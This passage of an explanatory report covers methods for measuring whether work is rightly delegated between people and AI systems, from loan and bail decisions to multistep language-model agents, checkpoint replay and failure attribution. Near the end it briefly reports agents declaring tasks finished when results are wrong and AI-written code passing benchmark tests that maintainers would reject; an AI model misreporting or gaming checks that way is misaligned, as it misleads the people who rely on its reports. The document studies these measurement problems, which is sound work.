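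With delegation, the reviewers being compared must also be equally good at the work they keep, which is hard to ensure. A defendant's release is the same whichever judge orders it, but the outcome of a kept item depends on the skill of the reviewer who handles it. If the second reviewer is better at the work, the estimated benefit of delegation will include the effect of their skill. It is safer to use the same reviewers throughout and encourage them to delegate more on randomly chosen days.

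Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 80 of 100 applicants, of whom 12 default, and a stricter one approves 60 of 100, of whom 7 default. To test an AI, the researcher starts with the 80 applicants the lenient officer approved and has the AI refuse the 20 it rates riskiest. If 8 of those 20 defaulted, the AI's 60 approvals include 4 defaults, compared with the stricter officer's 7. The calculation uses only known outcomes, so the researcher doesn't have to guess whether a refused applicant would have defaulted.

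Contraction can't test an AI that would approve more people than the most lenient officer does. It also leaves out the 20 people whom that officer refused, some of whom the AI might have approved. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several later studies, including Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), that also compare algorithms with people by using differences in decision-makers' decision rates.

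When an algorithm decides who handles each item, evaluators can also compare accuracy just below and just above its threshold. Suppose a system sends an item to a person whenever its score for needing human attention reaches 0.60. Items scoring 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike, but the AI handles one and a person handles the other. If the AI is right on 68% of items just below the threshold and people are right on 75% of those just above it, human handling raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points near the threshold. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* recommends this method, called regression discontinuity, for cases where nobody can run the AI on the items people handled. It requires that the expected accuracy of both parties changes smoothly around the threshold. The result can justify moving the threshold a little, but it doesn't apply to items far from it.

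### Bounds under stated assumptions

A manager who doubts all these conditions can make a weaker assumption and accept a range of answers. Suppose the AI's accuracy on kept items is within 10 points of its 77.5% on delegated ones. It would then get between 40.5 and 52.5 of the 60 kept items right, and delegating everything would score between 71.5 and 83.5. This range is far narrower than 31 to 91, but it includes the team's 76, so the manager still can't tell whether delegating everything would do better. It would do better only if the AI were right on more than 75% of the kept items, which is just 2.5 points below its accuracy on delegated ones.

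Another plausible assumption is that people are no better at the items they delegate than at those they keep. The person would then get at most 30 of the 40 delegated items right (75%) and score at most 75 alone. The team scored 76, so delegation helped by at least 1 point. The assumption doesn't limit how much worse the person is on delegated items, so the gain could be anywhere from 1 point to 31.

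Selective labels allow similar bounds. If an AI would have approved a loan that an officer refused, one of them is wrong, but nobody knows which. D'Amour gives the width of the resulting range for the difference in cost between them as

width = (1 + w) × share of cases that the person refused and the AI would approve

In Dane County, the unaided judge required cash bail against the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in 89 of the 943 hearings (9.4%). If all errors count equally, the difference in error rates between the judge and the assessment could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. When the judge saw the recommendation, the share of such decisions was 7.4% and the range was about 15 points wide.

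Ben-Michael and colleagues combined both halves of the trial, which narrowed the range enough to reach some conclusions. Used alone, the assessment would have misclassified significantly more people than the judge did, with or without advice, when predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime. It would have required cash bail from too many people who posed no such risk. The comparison was possible because the assessment was usually harsher than the judge. In 195 of the 284 hearings where the unaided judge disagreed with it, the judge had released the person without cash bail, so the outcome was known.

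### Cues that are missing from the log

Weighting and prediction both fail if people delegate based on something the log doesn't contain. Suppose the log in the worked example doesn't record whether the person felt sure. The manager can then only assume that the person has a 60% chance of keeping any item, and weighting estimates the score the person would get alone as 45/0.6 = 75, when the true score is 67. The estimated gain from delegation falls from about 9 points to 1, although the method and the 100 decisions are the same.

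The error can be much larger for an expert. The doctor from the discussion of calibration has a 95% chance of correctly diagnosing a patient they know well and a 45% chance with a stranger with identical records. If they keep the patients they know and delegate the strangers, their logged accuracy on kept cases will be 95%. Any adjustment based on the records will predict that the doctor would have been 95% accurate on the delegated cases too.

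Gao and colleagues note that experts may have side information that the algorithm can't use, but exclude this possibility because it would violate ignorability. Such information is often the main reason for keeping a person involved, so adjustment is least trustworthy where the person has the most to contribute.

Some methods are designed to allow for hidden cues, which the decision-maker sees but the records don't contain. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) trains a system to divide decisions between an algorithm and people in a way that is robust to these cues, using health records as its example. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for certain ways of scoring errors when there are hidden cues, and gives a single estimate only if ignorability and overlap hold.

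The easiest precaution is to have people record their confidence, and their reason for keeping or delegating, before they know the result. A random audit can then check whether the weighting adjustment has worked. Without the confidence record, weighting implies that the person would get 75% of the delegated items right. If the person redid 40 randomly chosen delegated items and got 22 right, their accuracy would be 55%, with a margin of about 15 points, which is enough to reject the 75% estimate.

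## Measuring delegation of multistep tasks to language-model agents

The measures so far score single items, such as one loan application or one photograph. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. People delegate a whole piece of work to an agent, such as reconciling a month of invoices or fixing a bug, and may correct the agent or take the work back partway through. The aim is still to find out whether the right work went to the right party, but this requires more records and a way to compare costs.

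### What changes when a task has many steps

When an agent carries out a multistep task, the unit of delegation is no longer obvious. A market report could count as one handover or as twenty, one for each search, table and paragraph. A person who plans the report and has the agent write it has delegated nearly all of the words but none of the planning. Researchers should choose the unit before they collect data. A sensible choice is the smallest piece of work that the person could have kept while handing over the rest.

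Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement and switch rates assume clear decision points, whereas people work with a language model over many turns. They suggest measuring how much of the output people use, for example by the edit distance between a draft and the final version (how many changes separate the two). This doesn't show whether people were right to use the output, which may be only partly correct. Fixing one wrong tax rate in a spreadsheet takes only a small edit, and a draft may go unedited because nobody checked it.

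When there is no single right answer, they recommend checking later outcomes, such as whether the person achieved their goal, even if that takes weeks. They would count it as over-reliance if the person relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This has the same weakness as the outcome standard in the first section, because a person can delegate sensibly and still get a bad result.

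Time also matters more when people delegate multistep tasks. The person has to brief the agent, review its work and sometimes redo it, so delegating can waste time even when the result is correct.

### An expected-cost rule

Suppose that a person never makes a mistake on a task and that they redo any failure they catch. The expected cost of delegating it is then

cost = b + (1 − p) × [c × T + (1 − c) × M]

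where b is the time spent on briefing and review, p is the agent's chance of success, c is the share of failures that review catches, T is the time the person needs to do the task, and M is the cost of a missed failure, expressed in minutes.

Suppose the task takes the person 120 minutes, briefing and review take 30, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, review catches 90% of failures, and a missed failure costs 300. Delegating then costs

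30 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 300) = 30 + 0.4 × 138 = 85 minutes

which is about 35 minutes less than doing the task. The two options cost the same when

p = 1 − (T − b) / [c × T + (1 − c) × M] = 1 − 90/138 = 35%

An agent that usually fails can therefore be worth using if checking its work is much quicker than doing it.

Out of 100 such handovers, 60 would take 30 minutes each, 36 would take 150 minutes and 4 would take 330 minutes. In 40 cases, delegating would take longer than doing the task without the agent, even though delegating was the better choice every time given what was known beforehand.

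The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost of delegating | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 minutes | 35% |
| Review catches only 60% of failures | 107 | 53% |
| Briefing and review take 60 minutes | 115 | 57% |
| A missed failure costs 3,000 | 193 | 78% |
| Review wrongly rejects 10% of good work, which the person redoes | 92 | 38% |
| The person can reuse part of a failed attempt and finish in 80 minutes | 71 | 12% |

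A person can also use the rule to decide how much review is worthwhile. If ten more minutes of review per task caught every failure, the person would avoid 4 missed failures per 100 tasks. Catching each one would save 180 minutes, because the person would spend 120 minutes redoing the task instead of losing 300. This saves an average of about 7 minutes per task, which is less than the ten minutes of added review, so the extra review isn't worthwhile. It would be if each missed failure lost the person 3,000 minutes.

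The rule ignores waiting time, which is reasonable if the person can do something else in the meantime. If they have to sit through a 40-minute run, delegating takes 125 minutes and no longer saves time. The rule also assumes that people make no errors in their own work. If 5% of it contains an unnoticed error that loses 300 minutes, keeping the task takes 135 minutes and delegating it takes 91, so delegating saves 44 minutes instead of 35.

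### How errors add up over several steps

If a task has five steps and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To succeed on 90% of whole tasks, it would need to get each step right about 98% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every step has to be right and that errors are independent and never corrected. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, which raises the success rate. Measuring success on whole tasks is therefore better than multiplying the success rates for separate steps.

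If this agent were scored by the share of steps it gets right, it would score 90%, although it fails on 41% of tasks. Such a score is useful if the person can keep the correct steps and repair the others, but misleading if a single wrong step makes the whole result useless.

Delegating part of a task may take less time than delegating all of it. Suppose the agent is 97% reliable on four of the five steps and 67% reliable on the other. It again succeeds on about 59% of whole tasks, and delegating everything takes 86 minutes. If the person does the unreliable step, which takes 24 minutes, the agent gets the other four steps right 89% of the time and the total time falls to 70 minutes. The person should keep that step unless splitting the task adds more than 16 minutes of briefing and review. The person could not identify this option from a log that recorded only whole tasks.

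### Recording each handover

To use the rule, an organization needs a record of every handover. The record should include the instructions, the files and permissions the agent started with, the version of the agent, and the minutes the person spent on briefing, review and repairs. It should also show when and why the person took the work back. If someone stops the agent partway, the record should mark the run as stopped, not failed, because nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded.

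Before the agent starts, the person should write down how likely it is to succeed and how long they would take to do the task themselves. These forecasts help distinguish bad luck from bad judgement. Suppose someone expects a 75% success rate on tasks like the one above and the agent achieves 60%. They overestimated the agent, but both figures are above the break-even rate of 35%, so delegating was still the right decision. The same 15-point error would matter if they expected 45% and the agent achieved 30%, because delegating would then take 127 minutes per task on average, compared with 120 if they did the work themselves.

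Asking people afterwards how much time AI saved them is a poor substitute for timing the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

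That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that a follow-up suggested a speed-up, but that the estimate was unreliable. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. If AI helps most with those tasks, the follow-up underestimated its benefit.

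Finally, someone who doesn't know who did the work should score the results, using criteria the organization set in advance. The sample should include tasks that people did alone, or the scorer will know everything came from an agent. If there is no single right answer, several people should score each result, and the organization should report how closely they agree.

### Replaying from a checkpoint

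The record shows how the task went with the person or agent that did it. To find out how the other would have done, researchers can save the state of the work before a step and have both continue from there. Long tasks are seldom alike, so this is often more practical than the weighting methods in the previous section, which need many similar items.

*RippleCP* (2026) describes checkpoints for coding agents that contain the project's files, the transcript and the facts the agent had discovered. Saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average, and restoring it took 9.7. The checkpoints don't include running programs or open tool sessions, so a restored agent may behave differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that there was no reported measurement of how faithful the replays were for two earlier replay methods. Researchers can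 measure this by restoring checkpoints without changing anything and comparing the agent's success rate with its rate in uninterrupted runs.

An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for this when they test whether language models can repair another agent's failures. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action:

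causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The tasks took place in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The researchers replayed every recorded action up to the chosen step and checked that each result matched the original exactly. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, although no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. The method suits recurring failures, and the researchers kept only runs in which the original action rarely led to success (3.5% of the time on average).

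The same design could test a handover if a person supplied the new action. Suppose the agent succeeds in 2 of 10 continuations when it does the third step itself and in 7 of 10 when a person does that step. The person's step raises the success rate by an estimated 50 percentage points, but with so few runs the margin of error is about 38 points, so researchers would need to average over many tasks. The person also must not have seen how the original run ended, and the time they need to read the history should count against taking the work back.

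Nobody can call back a sent email or a paid refund, so researchers have to replay such tasks in a copy of the system.

### Tracing the step where a task was lost

Finding where a task went wrong helps an organization decide what to change. The instructions may have been unclear, or the reviewer may have missed a visible failure. Having a person replay the failed step can also show whether the failure was a delegation error or an execution error.

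In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. They built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

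Newer methods are more accurate. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a language model map how each step uses the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. With the best of three models, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs and the right agent in 72.3%. Much of the improvement comes from the method, since the same three models named the right step only 15–18% of the time when they just read the whole log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found no consistent improvement from larger models.

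The simple method may be enough for someone who only wants to know where to start looking. It came within three steps of the labelled error in 61–73% of runs, compared with 69–72% for Deng and colleagues' method.

Scores are much higher on a successor called Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed, which labels the faulty step more reliably than an expert's opinion does. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in up to 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs, and even the simple method found it in 68–72%.

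Inserted errors can be easy to spot from cues unrelated to what makes them errors, though. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step separately, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. It still found 95–100% of the errors in the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning. In one of those systems, the inserted error was the last step with recorded reasoning in all but one run, so picking that step was right 99.7% of the time.

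On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. An organization that wants to diagnose its own agents should therefore test an attribution method on natural failures, even though it will have fewer of these than inserted ones.

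Some runs fail for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and set aside 12 for this reason. A method that always attributes failure to one of the agent's steps will misclassify such runs.

Because of these limits, an automatic diagnosis is best used to choose which step to replay.

### People and agents making advertisements

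The largest experiment here on people working with agents shows that delegation rates are hard to interpret. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but it could not submit an advertisement. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

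People paired with an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements per person than people paired with each other. The totals imply about 5.8 advertisements for each person with an agent and 7.7 for each pair of people, so the agent replaced part of a second person's output. The experiment had no participants working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to what one person would have produced.

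Ju and Aral measured delegation as the share of the text that a participant's partner wrote, which was 58% with an AI partner and 50% with a human one. The 50% is true by definition, since whatever one member of a human pair doesn't write, the other does. The researchers identified the AI's text by looking for sudden additions of more than ten characters, so the 58% is approximate.

Human raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Delegating the text but not the images might therefore have produced better advertisements, but the experiment did not test that division of work. Teams that delegated more wrote better text, but delegating may not have been the cause. People gave the agent more of the writing after praising its work, so good text may have led them to delegate.

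The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and reading time. The estimates imply that better text raised the human-AI teams' click rate by about 1%, which was too small for the field test to detect because the margin of error on the overall comparison was about 5%.

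Two other results matter for measuring open-ended work. An AI that rated the advertisements scored the two groups' images equally, although human raters saw a difference. The human-AI teams' text was also more alike from one advertisement to the next. Scoring each advertisement separately would not reveal this similarity, which would matter to an advertiser who wants variety.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

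Agents can also delegate to other agents. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on three sets of tasks covering general research, customer service and the use of software functions. Each model could pass part of a task to any of the others. No person delegated anything, so the results may not apply to people. However, the results show why it is useful to score the choice of delegate separately from the final result.

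The main measure, routing fidelity, is the share of handovers that went to the model with the best record on the skill required. It was 14.2% when models knew only one another's names and 29.5% when they could look up each other's records during the task. When the instructions also described the other models, it was between 7.5% and 20.8%, depending on how the researchers had written the descriptions. Extra information hardly changed task scores. In every condition, the average on each set of tasks was between 2.3 points lower and 0.3 points higher than without the information, and the differences were not significant overall.

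The number of handovers explains much of this. The 14.2% comes from 339 scored handovers and the 29.5% from 122, so the number that went to the best model fell from about 48 to 36. Each condition included about 4,700 task attempts, so even if all 36 handovers had turned a failed attempt into a success, the average score would have risen by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also estimated that perfect delegation would raise scores by 15 to 31 points. They compared each model's results with what it might have achieved by giving the whole task to the model with the best record on the main skill involved. Much of the gain would come from replacing weak models with strong ones. One weak model's estimated score on the research tasks rose from 17% to 80%. The estimate may be too high because it rests on a small sample (32 research tasks), in which the best-scoring model has usually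 been a little lucky.

The names of measures need as much care here as in the advice setting. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) reports a "delegation precision" of 84%, meaning that the receiving agent got 84% of delegated tasks right. This doesn't show whether the first agent would have got them right too. When the researchers switched delegation off, accuracy on 700 tasks fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, a loss of about 36 correct answers. The system had delegated 218 tasks, so delegation produced a net gain of roughly one correct answer for every six tasks delegated.

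### Approvals, interruptions and completed runs

Companies that provide agents can easily count how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reported both for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

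Together, the approval and interruption figures suggest that experienced users stopped checking every action and stepped in when something looked wrong. This explanation is more plausible than carelessness, which the approvals alone might suggest, or reduced trust in the agent, which the interruptions alone might suggest. Neither figure measures whether users stepped in at the right moments.

Approval rates also depend on what the agent asks permission to do. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 80 are to read harmless files and 20 are risky. The person refuses 5 of the risky ones, so the approval rate is 95%. If an update stops the agent from asking about harmless files, the rate falls to 75%, although the person makes the same decisions about the risky requests.

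The best way to judge an interruption is by its effect. Canale and Soulis did this with language models as supervisors, which watched runs and could replace one action before it took effect. They included successful runs so that unnecessary interruptions would count against a supervisor, and deducted 5 points for every interruption. One model that was among the best at explaining failures afterwards was the worst of five at preventing them, with a score 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A reviewer who can explain a failure afterwards may therefore not notice it in time.

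Counting completed runs can overstate or understate how often an agent succeeds. An agent may declare a task finished when the result is wrong, or it may complete the task and keep going. In the same study, 26 of the 31 runs that reached the step limit had already achieved the correct result.

Work can also pass an automatic test without being acceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had software project maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. The share of changes that reviewers accept is a better measure, but it leaves out the time they spent reviewing and rewriting. Under the expected-cost rule, a change that takes two hours to repair is a failure even if the project eventually accepts it.

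### Why measurements go out of date

Suppose a new agent raises the success rate in the worked task from 60% to 90%. Delegating then takes 44 minutes instead of 85, and 30 of those 44 minutes go to briefing and review. Failures previously took the most time, but now briefing and review do. Preventing the remaining failures would save an organization at most 14 more minutes per task.

The measurements also become less precise. With a 90% success rate, 100 tasks produce only 10 failures, too few to estimate what share reviewers catch. Reviewers who rarely see a failure may also check less carefully, so a better agent could leave more errors in the finished work. If reviewers caught only half the failures, delegating would take 51 minutes, still much less than doing the task, but 5 tasks in 100 would contain a missed failure instead of 4.

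People also change what they delegate. If they give a better agent harder tasks, its logged success rate may stay at 60% even though the agent has improved. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with every new version separates changes in the agent from changes in the tasks people delegate. That set eventually becomes too easy or ends up in the training data of new models, so it needs new tasks from time to time.

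Benchmarks of failures have the same problem, because newer agents may make different mistakes from the ones recorded. Canale and Soulis generate their tasks automatically and collect failures from current agents, so that others can rebuild the benchmark as agents improve. They have not yet been able to test whether this works.
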